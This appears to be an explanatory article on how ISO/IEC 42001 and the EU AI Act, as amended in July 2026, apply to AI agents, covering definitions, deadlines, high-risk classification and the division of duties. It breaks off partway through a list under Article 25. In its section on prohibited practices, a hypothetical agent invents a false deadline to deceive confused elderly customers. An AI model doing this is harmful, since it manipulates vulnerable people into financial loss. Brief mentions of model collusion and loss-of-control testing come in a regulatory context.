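# How ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act apply to AI agents

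## What are AI agents, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans steps towards a goal and carries them out through software tools, with limited human approval of each step. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a voluntary international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, and an outside auditor can certify an organisation against it. The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, dates from the summer of 2024 and is binding law on AI systems and on the general-purpose models beneath many of them. Organisations in Europe that build or use agents commonly work with both, but neither has a chapter on agents, so these organisations have to work out how the general rules apply.

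### How an agent works

Most current agents are built around a large language model. Other software connects the model to tools such as a database, a mailbox, a web browser or a payment system. When the agent receives a goal, it drafts a plan, calls a tool, reads the result and revises the plan. It keeps calling tools and revising the plan until it reaches the goal, gives up or hands the matter to a person.

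Suppose an accounts department instructs an agent to pay the week's supplier invoices. The agent plans to compare each invoice with its purchase order and release the payment if the two agree. It looks up the first order in the accounting system and finds a price of €4,000, but the invoice is for €4,400. It takes that payment out of the plan, searches the mailbox for an agreed price rise, finds none, emails the supplier and flags the invoice for a manager. It then pays the other invoices. At the end of the day, the manager sees only the flagged invoice. Nobody approved the search, the email or the individual payments.

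*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a legal analysis for companies that build agents, lists five properties that distinguish agents from other AI systems. All five appear in the invoice example, and each makes governance harder in a different way.

The first property on their list is planning. The agent breaks the goal into sub-tasks and chooses their order, so its developer cannot write down every possible sequence of actions in advance. For example, nobody programmed the agent to respond to a €400 discrepancy by searching the mailbox. They consider the second property, tool use, the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own, which can write something wrong about an invoice but cannot pay it.

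Third, the agent carries out intermediate steps without a person approving each one. Some agents need confirmation for every action, while others run a long chain of actions unattended, and the organisation that sets up the agent usually has some choice about how much approval to require. Fourth, the agent changes things outside itself by sending messages, writing files, editing records or moving money, so a manager may learn of a mistaken payment only after it has been made. Finally, the agent adapts to feedback. It evaluates the result of each action and may retry, change its approach or escalate, so the same instruction can lead to different actions on different days.

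### Agents in the Act's vocabulary

European law does not define an AI agent. The EU AI Act mainly regulates AI systems, which Article 3(1) defines as machine-based systems that operate with varying levels of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infer from their input how to generate outputs "that can influence physical or virtual environments". Nannini and colleagues conclude that agents satisfy every element of this definition. Varying levels of autonomy include everything from agents that constantly ask for confirmation to agents that never do, and influencing environments includes using tools.

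The European Commission reaches nearly the same conclusion, though it calls its views on agents "only preliminary". According to its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, agents are not a separate category, but the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are sufficient to cover them. The Commission describes an agent more loosely than Nannini and colleagues do, as something that takes in input from its environment and executes actions that may affect that environment. A chatbot that looks up one order number would arguably fit this description while lacking most of the five properties. The difference matters little because the Act attaches no duty to the word "agent".

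The EU nonetheless added a reference to agentic AI when it amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), commonly called the Digital Omnibus on AI. A new Annex XIV lists codes for the types of AI system that outside assessment bodies may apply to assess, and code AIH 0401 covers systems based on emerging technologies "including Agentic AI". The annex does not define the term. An assessment body uses the code to describe its field of competence, and the code adds no duty for anyone who builds or uses an agent.

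A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The large language models behind most agents are examples. The Act regulates the model separately from any system built on it. If a software company builds the invoice agent on another company's model, the Act sets one group of duties for the model and another for the agent, and different companies may hold them.

### ISO/IEC 42001 in outline

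ISO and IEC are the international bodies through which national standards organisations agree on common technical standards. ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO's *Information technology*, 2023) contains requirements for an AI management system. A management system is the set of policies, roles, objectives and processes by which an organisation directs some part of its work, and it need not involve any software. For the accounts department, it would include a rule on who may approve a new agent, a method for assessing the agent's risks, training for the staff who work with it, and a routine for finding and correcting failures.

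The standard therefore sets requirements for organisations, and any organisation that provides or uses AI-based products or services can apply it, whatever its size. A certificate covers how a company runs its AI within a scope the company defines, and does not certify the invoice agent itself.

The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 are in clauses 4 to 10. An organisation first works out its context, including its role towards each AI system and the laws that apply to it (clause 4). Top management sets a policy and assigns responsibilities (clause 5). Planning includes risk assessment, risk treatment and an assessment of the system's impact on individuals and society (clause 6). The remaining clauses cover resources, competence and documentation (clause 7), day-to-day operation (clause 8), monitoring, internal audit and management review (clause 9), and correction and improvement (clause 10).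 Other ISO management standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, have the same clause structure, so a company certified to one of them can extend its existing procedures.

Annex A adds a reference list of measures, or controls. Mohandas, in an introduction to the annex, counts 38 controls under nine objectives. An organisation does not have to adopt all of them and may add its own, but it must produce a statement of applicability, a document that lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. Two certified companies can therefore have quite different controls.

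ISO/IEC 42001 certification is optional and works much as it does for other management standards. According to DQS, a certification body, independent auditors assess the management system in two stages. If the system conforms, the organization receives a certificate, which it maintains through periodic surveillance audits. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006:2025, sets rules for the certifiers. These include rules on audit time, audit team selection, and suspension or withdrawal of certificates, according to a summary by iTeh Standards, which sells standards.

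The standard's outline does not mention agents. Its introduction comes close when it lists AI systems that keep learning, and so change their behaviour during use, among those that need special consideration. In March 2026 the European standards body CEN approved the text unchanged as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, and national standards bodies had until September to adopt it. Approval as a European standard does not by itself give it any legal effect under the AI Act.

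### The EU AI Act in outline

The Act is one of the EU's product-safety laws, like those for machinery, toys and medical devices. These laws place the main burden on whoever puts a product on the market. For the riskiest AI systems, that party must show before release that the system meets set requirements (a check called a conformity assessment) and must keep monitoring it afterwards. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, calls the Act the rulebook and ISO/IEC 42001 the operating system. This describes the two texts fairly, but a company can have well-run procedures and still sell a system that breaks the Act's rules.

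Duties under the Act depend on role, and most fall on providers and deployers. A provider, in the definition reproduced in Ropes & Gray's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024), is a person or body that develops an AI system or GPAI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional activity. In the invoice example, the software company is the provider of the agent, and the business whose bills the agent pays is the deployer. A business that builds an agent for its own staff and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer.

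Duties also depend on risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, divides AI systems into four levels:

- Unacceptable risk. The Act bans nine practices outright, among them social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and harmful manipulation. For agents, the Commission singles out the bans on manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and notes that compliance may require safeguards in an agent's design.
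- High risk. These systems are lawful but carry the heaviest duties, including risk management, logging, human oversight, cybersecurity and a documented quality management system. Software that sorts CVs is an example, as are credit scoring, exam scoring and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery.
- Limited risk. Transparency duties apply here, mainly under Article 50. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and providers must mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it.
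- Minimal or no risk, where the Act adds almost nothing.

The EU AI Act uses two lists to define high-risk systems, and the rules for each list start to apply on different dates. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and access to essential services. Annex I lists existing product laws, and an AI system can be high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws or a safety component of such a product. Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on the provider's intended purpose for it, and hardly at all on whether it is an agent.

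GPAI models have their own rules outside this scale. Their providers must meet documentation and transparency requirements, and providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the whole Union. These rules are relevant to agents because, as the Commission notes, a model's level of autonomy and its use of tools can be decisive when it designates a model as one with systemic risk. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises the models and some of the systems that their developers build on them.

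### The timetable since July 2026

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing those stages. Parliament and Council agreed the final text of the amending law, the Omnibus, in June 2026. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties for Annex III systems would have begun. The dates below follow the amended law and the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

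| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy duty, the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of GPAI model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties in Article 50; enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; end of the transition for marking AI-generated content |
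| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I products |

In December 2026, much of the Act already binds the people behind an agent, whatever its risk level. The prohibitions apply to both providers and deployers. Both must also take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who work with the agent. The earlier wording required them to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but the Omnibus softened this duty, and the new Article 4 expressly does not oblige them to guarantee any level in any individual. If an agent deals with people or generates content, Article 50 also applies. The company behind the underlying model has had its own duties since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. For the most advanced models, the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to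 AI Act obligations* lists requests for information, evaluations of the model, withdrawal from the market and fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, though the AI Office prefers to begin with technical talks.

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format. This duty has applied from the start to systems new to the market since 2 August 2026. Under a new Article 111(4), providers of systems already on the market before that day had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Jarovsky (2026) noted the end of this transition that day in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for smaller companies. The duty has exceptions, including one for tools that only assist with standard editing, so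 a provider whose agent drafts letters has to check whether that exception applies.

The Act's high-risk duties were delayed by sixteen months for Annex III systems and twelve months for Annex I products. The delay applies to both providers and deployers, and it also moves the cut-off for older systems. If a provider lawfully places a high-risk system on the market before the cut-off, the high-risk duties apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

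In the recitals of the Omnibus, the European Union said it delayed the rules because the technical standards that providers were supposed to rely on and the national authorities that would supervise them were late. It said that keeping the August 2026 date would have raised compliance costs without justification. Critics have attacked the decision from opposite sides. When the Commission published its proposal, Euronews (2025) quoted Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, who called it a strategy to "deregulate to accelerate" and warned that someone could be denied a loan because of a biased model without knowing it. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that the EU has only bought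 time.

The amending text supports Raposo on the substance of the high-risk requirements. In the version on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, the amendments leave unchanged Article 9 on risk management and Articles 12 to 15, which cover logging, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy and cybersecurity. These articles are the most directly relevant to agents. A company that began preparing an agent for them in 2025 now has more time to meet the same requirements.

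Many published guides still give the old dates. Ropes & Gray's 2024 timeline lists 2 August 2026 as a main milestone, which was correct at the time. An earlier edition of the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* has the full roll-out finishing on 2 August 2027, a year too early. Even Nannini and colleagues' April 2026 analysis describes the Omnibus as a proposal. A guide that gives August 2026 for recruitment or credit-scoring systems predates the amendment. Readers who have heard only that the EU postponed the AI Act may make the opposite mistake, which is at least as serious, and overlook the transparency, literacy and prohibition rules that authorities can already enforce.

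## When is an agent high-risk under the AI Act?

An agent is high-risk if its provider intends it for one of the sensitive uses in Annex III, or if it forms part of certain products that EU safety law already covers. An agent with an Annex III use may still qualify for an exemption. How independently the agent works does not affect its classification. To classify an agent, a provider also has to establish whether it is an AI system and whether the Act bans what it does.

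The most detailed guidance on these steps is in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The public consultation ran until 23 July, according to the Commission's summary page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The Commission still presented the text as a draft in September, and no report of its adoption has appeared since.

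Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy still expects the market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, to start from the Commission's interpretation. A provider that classifies an agent differently would need to document its reasons.

### Is an agent an AI system?

The invoice agent described earlier meets each element of Article 3(1). It is machine-based because it runs on computers. It has some autonomy because it can decide to search the mailbox without asking anyone. Its explicit objective is to pay the correct invoices. It infers what to do next from the invoice and the purchase order. Its outputs include content (the email to the supplier) and decisions (to pay or to hold), and they change a virtual environment (the accounting records and the bank account).

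The remaining element, adaptiveness, is optional. Under the definition, a system "may" adapt after deployment, so an agent that never changes its behaviour still qualifies. Nannini and colleagues count an agent's memory, its adjustments to feedback, and in-context learning as adaptiveness. In in-context learning, a model picks up a pattern from the text it is given.

Inference is the element of the Act's definition of an AI system most likely to exclude a product sold as an "agent". Recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A program that pays every invoice whose total matches the order and rejects all others is therefore probably not an AI system, even if its seller calls it an agent.

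The European Commission reaches the same conclusion by different reasoning. An agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model and has some form of interface, which is one of the components that turn a model into a system under recital 97. The Commission writes "typically" because people use the word "agent" for quite different things. Its views are still preliminary, and it says it may develop strategies for the risks that agents pose. The AI Office has also invited tenders for technical help with AI safety, including evaluating the safety and security of agents.

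The Annex XIV code that names agentic AI does not affect whether an agent is high-risk, because the Act's definitions in Article 3 and classification rules in Article 6 do not depend on it.

### Prohibited practices

A provider should check the prohibitions in Article 5 before the high-risk rules, since no safeguard makes a banned practice lawful. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies if the technique materially distorts a person's behaviour, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) applies a similar test to systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

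Both bans cover a system's effect as well as its objective, which matters when an agent chooses its own methods. Suppose a company instructs an agent to persuade customers not to cancel an expensive contract. The agent tries several approaches and finds that inventing a deadline works well on elderly customers who are easily confused. Nobody designed that tactic, but if the customers lose a significant amount of money, the provider may struggle to argue that the ban does not apply. An irritating sales message would not cause enough harm to be banned.

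The ban on generating non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material has been in force since 2 December 2026. According to the recitals of the amending law, it also covers systems not intended to generate such material, if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. The provider of a general office agent with an image-editing tool therefore has to consider the ban, even if it doesn't intend the agent to be used this way.

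An agent that recognises emotions can be either prohibited or high-risk. The Act bans using an agent to infer call-centre workers' moods from their voices unless the purpose is medical or safety-related. According to the European Commission, emotion recognition outside workplaces and schools is lawful but high-risk, which would include an agent that infers anger from a customer's voice. An agent that infers emotion only from the words a customer types probably falls under neither rule, because the Commission does not treat the content of typed text as biometric data, though it does treat the way a person types as biometric.

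### Agents in regulated products

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must require a third-party conformity assessment. The Annex I laws cover products such as medical devices, lifts and toys.

The July 2026 amendment narrowed the meaning of "safety component" because the European Union was concerned that the old definition could make too many systems high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Components used only for user assistance, performance optimisation, automation or convenience do not qualify, nor does AI qualify merely because it operates inside a regulated product. An agent that books a lift's service visits to reduce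 downtime would not be a safety component, but one that stops the lift when a brake is failing would be.

Some product laws let a manufacturer choose a procedure based on harmonised standards instead of third-party assessment. The recitals confirm that manufacturers keep this choice when the product contains high-risk AI, so the third-party assessment condition in Article 6(1) does not automatically require outside assessment of such a product.

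### Annex III and the intended purpose

Most agents do office work and have nothing to do with regulated products. For them, the question is whether the provider intends them for a use in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
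- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Each area covers only the specific uses listed under it, so an agent is not high-risk just because it works in one of these areas. Within employment, for example, point 4(a) covers recruitment and selection, and point 4(b) covers decisions on promotion, dismissal and working terms, allocating tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring and evaluating workers.

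An agent's intended purpose is the use that its provider specifies in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, including the context and conditions of use. According to the European Commission, "the only relevant determinant" at this step is whether that purpose includes a use listed in Annex III, so the agent's architecture is irrelevant.

Suppose a company sells an agent that can read documents, search a mailbox and write reports. Customers use it to summarise meetings, as the company intended. Annex III does not list this use, so the agent is not high-risk. The company then sells the same software to read job applications and pick out the five best candidates. This is a recruitment use under point 4(a) of Annex III, so the agent sold for it is high-risk, even if the company has changed only the instructions and the sales brochure.

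An agent that only summarises meetings can still fall within Annex III. If the meetings are job interviews and the agent notes how convincing each candidate was, it is evaluating candidates. The Commission reads "evaluate" to include qualitative judgements, and the agent needs only to appreciably influence the hiring decision, not make it. If the agent summarises staff meetings and tells managers who contributed least, it falls under point 4(b), which covers monitoring workers.

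Whether an agent is high-risk also depends on who uses its output. In one of the Commission's examples, a jobseeker uses a system that ranks vacancies and recommends the most suitable ones. This system is outside Annex III because the jobseeker controls it and no employer sees the result. In another example, an employment agency uses a system to rank candidates for vacancies or suggest vacancies to jobseekers, which is high-risk because it affects who hears about which job.

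Human approval does not change the classification. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include a tool that scores and ranks candidates for recruiters who remain free to override it. Providers of high-risk systems must meet a human oversight requirement, so they cannot use oversight to leave the category. Likewise, if the accounts department removes every approval step from its invoice agent, the agent becomes riskier to run but does not become high-risk under the Act.

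Nannini and colleagues base their taxonomy of nine agent categories on the same idea. They find that the vast majority of agents have the same basic design, a language model that calls tools, so the design doesn't show which agents carry heavy legal duties. Those duties depend on an agent's domain, its external actions and whose rights those actions affect. Four of the categories show how much the duties vary.

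| Category | Typical actions | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Screens CVs, ranks candidates, schedules interviews | Yes, under Annex III, point 4(a) |
| Finance and accounting | Checks invoices, triggers payments, reconciles accounts | Only if it assesses creditworthiness (point 5(b)) |
| Customer service | Answers queries, processes refunds, changes orders | Only if it forms part of credit or insurance decisions |
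| Coding | Writes, tests and deploys code | No high-risk use listed |

The table is a starting point, but a provider still has to look at the particular agent. For instance, point 5(b) concerns the creditworthiness of natural persons. The European Commission reads it as excluding an agent that checks only the balance sheets of corporate customers, but including one that also examines the finances of private individuals, even if they are a small part of its work.

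### Exemptions under Article 6(3)

An agent with an Annex III purpose can still escape the high-risk duties if it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. Article 6(3) contains four grounds for this exemption, and one is enough:

- The agent performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting documents into structured data or detecting duplicate applications. Labelling documents as "useful" or "less useful" is already a value judgement and does not qualify.
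- It improves the result of work that a person has completed, for example by making the text of a decision clearer. It may not produce a materially different result.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's inconsistent grading, and does not replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing files or finding the relevant legal provisions. A recommendation on an individual case is more than preparation.

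The European Commission wants providers to read these grounds narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. However, a system that meets one of the grounds can be exempt even if some risk remains, because there is no further test of whether it is dangerous.

The Commission's recruitment examples show how small a task has to be to avoid high-risk classification. A tool that schedules interviews is exempt, as is one that checks a lawyer's bar membership against the official register and returns "confirmed" or "not confirmed". But a tool that searches CV databases using criteria the recruiter types in, and returns a shortlist, is high-risk.

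In one pair of examples, a system that writes a job description from a recruiter's own list of tasks and qualifications is exempt, but one that works out the qualifications itself from a general description of the job is high-risk. This distinction is particularly difficult for agents, because they are useful largely for filling in such gaps. A provider who claims an exemption for an agent therefore has to limit what the agent may work out for itself, as well as describe its task narrowly.

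None of the four grounds applies if the system profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, reliability, health or behaviour. AI processing is always automated, so a provider only has to check whether the agent uses personal data to evaluate someone. Predicting who will be a reliable employee is profiling, but sorting people by age or height may not be. The people profiled need not be job applicants. The Commission gives the example of a system that looks for deviations from a company's past recruitment decisions. Such a system could be exempt, but this one is not because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

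A provider also cannot avoid high-risk classification by splitting an agent into small parts. The Commission assesses several AI systems as one system if together they materially influence a decision about an individual, and it expressly applies this to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. An interview scheduler sold separately is exempt, but a hiring agent that ranks candidates and then schedules their interviews is high-risk as a whole. A procedural function can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed or structure outputs that materially influence an individual case.

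The draft is inconsistent on this point. Its main passage on combined systems applies to agentic systems only where the linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A later passage denies the exemption to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating that condition. Read literally, the later passage would deny the exemption to a harmless document converter because an agent calls it. It is more plausible that the same condition applies, since the later passage refers back to the earlier discussion, though it cites the wrong paragraph number. The Commission should clarify this in the final text, because the answer determines whether agents with modest tasks can use Article 6(3).

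A provider assesses its own claim to an exemption and must document the assessment before it places the agent on the market or puts it into service. According to the Commission, the document should describe the agent's intended purpose and explain why the agent falls within Annex III, which ground for exemption applies and why, and why the agent does not profile anyone. The provider must also register the agent in a public EU database, which companies that buy agents can check. The July 2026 amendment simplified the information required for registration but kept the duty to register, which the European Union considers crucial for market surveillance and public accountability.

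If the exemption is valid, the high-risk duties of the provider and deployer do not apply. If it is not valid, a market surveillance authority can order the provider to bring the agent into compliance, and can fine the provider if it misclassified the agent to avoid the rules.

### General-purpose agents

The test works well for an agent with one job. But many companies sell agents that can handle almost any task on a computer, and they cannot foresee everything a customer will ask for. The same agent may plan travel for one customer and rank job applicants for another.

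According to the European Commission, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose then includes those uses. This applies particularly when the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. An agent advertised for "any office task" would be a clear candidate, since ranking CVs is a high-risk office task that current agents can easily perform.

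A provider can exclude the high-risk uses, but a clause in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote them. For example, forbidding recruitment in the contract does not exclude it if the demonstration video shows a recruiter using the agent. The Commission expects the limits to be clear, concrete and coherent across all materials. It does not prescribe technical limits, but they make the exclusion more credible. The provider can leave out connections to recruitment software and have the agent refuse requests to score applicants. If a customer still uses the agent for recruitment, the customer may take on the provider's duties by changing the agent's purpose.

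Alternatively, the provider can accept the high-risk classification and design for the most strictly regulated use it can foresee. It would then need full risk management, documentation, logging and oversight, even though most customers use the agent for harmless work. This is expensive, but it may suit a provider whose customers include banks and public authorities. A provider whose customers mostly use the agent for ordinary office work will usually do better to exclude the high-risk uses, or to sell a separate, compliant version for recruitment or lending.

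The Commission's approach is sensible when a provider profits from high-risk uses while disclaiming them in small print. It is less clearly sensible when a provider says little about what its agent is for. The Act treats reasonably foreseeable misuse as outside the intended purpose, but the Commission's draft lets a foreseeable use become part of that purpose if the provider has not excluded it. Whether ranking CVs counts as misuse or intended use can therefore depend on how carefully the provider wrote its documentation.

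However, a system is not high-risk just because it is capable of a high-risk use. In a footnote on recruitment, the European Commission explains that a system for comparing business tenders is not high-risk just because it could theoretically evaluate an offer from a self-employed person. The draft gives no general rule for how much a provider must do to rule a use out.

### Should autonomy count?

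Under these rules, most agents are not subject to the high-risk duties, however autonomous they are. The invoice agent can move large sums without approval, and a coding agent may be able to delete a company's production database, but neither has a purpose listed in Annex III. Nannini and colleagues note that a draft European cybersecurity standard identifies open-ended code execution as a risk. That standard supports Article 15, which applies only to high-risk systems, so the provider of an ordinary coding agent has no duty under the Act to meet it. They also cite legal scholars who find the Act's assumption of a static risk profile hard to sustain when systems adapt, delegate and act through chains of tools.

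The argument for the purpose test is that autonomy doesn't reliably predict harm. An agent that sorts holiday photographs overnight is highly autonomous and almost harmless. A program that only scores job applicants takes no action, but its score can keep someone from getting a job. A rule based on autonomy would burden the photograph sorter and miss the scoring program. The European Commission similarly defends the closed list in Annex III as a way to spare most AI systems in the listed areas an unnecessary burden.

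This is a good reason not to make every autonomous agent high-risk, but it does not fully answer the objection. Annex III mainly covers systems that judge people or control essential services. A mistaken payment or a deleted database is a different kind of harm. It comes from the agent's own actions, and for such harms the degree of autonomy matters.

The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add uses to it without a new law. Article 7 requires it to consider how autonomously a system acts and whether a person can override it. But any new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas, so the Commission could add another kind of employment agent, but Parliament and Council would have to amend the Act to cover office agents in general. Until then, the provider of the invoice agent has to observe the prohibitions, the literacy duty and any transparency duties that apply. The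 company itself sets the strictest limits on what the agent may do with company money.

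## Who carries the duties when several companies build and run an agent?

If an agent is high-risk, the company that sells it under its own name carries most of the duties, and the business that uses it has fewer. The developer of the underlying model has separate duties, which apply whatever the agent is for. A business that rebrands, alters or repurposes an agent may take on the duties of the company that built it.

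For example, a bank might use an agent to help assess consumers' loan applications, a high-risk use under Annex III. A model developer offers a large language model through an online interface. A software company builds the agent on that model and sells it to the bank. The agent queries a credit-history service that a data company runs. In the Act's terms, the developer is the provider of a GPAI model, the software company is the provider of an AI system, and the bank is the deployer. The data company is only a "third party", but the software company needs a written agreement with it.

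### The model developer

The developer of a model has the same basic duties whatever others build with it. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the developer must document how it trained and tested the model, including evaluation results, and give this to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It must also prepare separate documentation for companies that want to build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a company that builds an agent on an older model may still be waiting for its documentation.

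Developers of open-source models do not need either set of documentation if they publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

The Act presumes that a model is in the systemic-risk category if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer makes. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. In its guidelines on GPAI models, the European Commission (2025) advises developers to support this argument with information on the model's capabilities, including its expected tool use. The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for an exception, because the developer still has to assess and reduce the risk they address.

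artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* contains the additional duties for these models. The developer must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattack.

### What the GPAI Code says about agents

Developers can use the voluntary GPAI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet these duties. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, so a company that merely builds an agent on such a model has no commitments under it. But a developer that signs the Code has to consider agents when it assesses its model.

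The European Commission lists the relevant passages in its guidance on agents. Appendix 1.3 covers sources of systemic risk, including a model's ability to operate autonomously and plan over long periods, its access to tools, the level of human oversight, and its interactions with other AI systems. Under Appendix 3.2, the developer has to test the model with tools and supporting software like those in its expected use, since testing single answers would show little about how the model acts over many steps. Measure 5.1 gives techniques for "safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as ways to identify models, as an example of a safety measure.

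The Code also requires developers to evaluate whether a model tends to collude with other systems or fails to coordinate with them, as Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* notes. However, these tests examine one model's tendencies and cannot detect problems that arise only when particular models interact.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal analysis of the Act, describes how signatories to the Code must identify risks. They must all assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, but a risk counts as systemic only if it stems from the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. A loan agent that wrongly turns down a few hundred applicants would probably not meet that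 test. The Code therefore leaves most ordinary agent failures to the companies that build and use the agent.

Gardhouse and colleagues also write that following the Code gives developers a presumption of conformity, but under the Act only harmonised standards do that. Until such a standard exists, a developer may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, which is weaker than a presumption of conformity.

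### When changing a model creates a new provider

A company that trains an existing model further can become the provider of the modified model. The European Commission considers this exceptional. Under its guideline, the further training must use more than one third of the compute used to train the original model. If the original took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

An agent builder often won't know how much compute was used to train the original model. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a law firm's commentary, a builder that cannot estimate this should set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other GPAI model. Training a model further on a bank's old loan files would normally use far less than either. Even above the threshold, the builder only has to document its own changes and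 the new training data.

The guideline is not legally binding, and a court could set a different threshold. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guideline, so a builder well below one third faces little risk in practice.

The Commission uses compute as a proxy for a significant change in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Compute is a poor proxy for agents because connecting a model to a browser and a payment system takes no training compute, yet can change what the model can do far more than further training would. The Act covers that kind of change through its rules on AI systems, which are demanding only if the agent is high-risk.

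### The agent builder and the business

For a high-risk agent, the duties are split mainly between the provider and the deployer. The table compares the provider's duties in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16* with the deployer's in the European Commission's *Article 26*.

| Matter | Software company (provider) | Bank (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | Make it meet the technical requirements, from risk management to cybersecurity, and the EU's accessibility rules | Use it according to the instructions; ensure that input data under the bank's control is relevant and representative |
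| Organisation | Run a quality management system | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it |
| Before use | Complete a conformity assessment, sign an EU declaration of conformity, affix the CE marking, give its name and address, register the agent | Inform workers and their representatives if the agent will be used on them; public authorities must also check that the agent is registered |
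| Records | Keep the technical documentation, and the logs under its control | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Problems | Correct the agent and inform those affected | Monitor the agent, warn the provider and the authorities of risks, suspend use if necessary |
| People affected | Give deployers the information they need | Tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in the decision |
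| Authorities | Demonstrate conformity on a reasoned request | Cooperate with any action they take |

Banks can comply slightly more easily than other deployers because following the governance rules of financial services law fulfils their monitoring duty. They keep the logs with their other financial records.

Both companies must keep only the logs they control. If the data company alone holds the record of the agent's requests and the responses, neither duty covers it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports that thirty experts at a workshop saw this as an obstacle to oversight. A supervisor may see only the agent's final output, although the mistake happened earlier in a tool call, and another company may hold the logs needed to find it. The software company should therefore settle access to those logs in its contract with the data company.

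If the agent is not high-risk, neither list applies. The Act's general duties still apply, but otherwise the two companies' contract and other laws determine how they divide the work.

### How a company becomes the provider

The European Commission's *Article 25* describes three ways in which a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. This would happen if the bank offered the loan agent to smaller lenders under the bank's brand. The two companies may agree by contract to divide the obligations differently.
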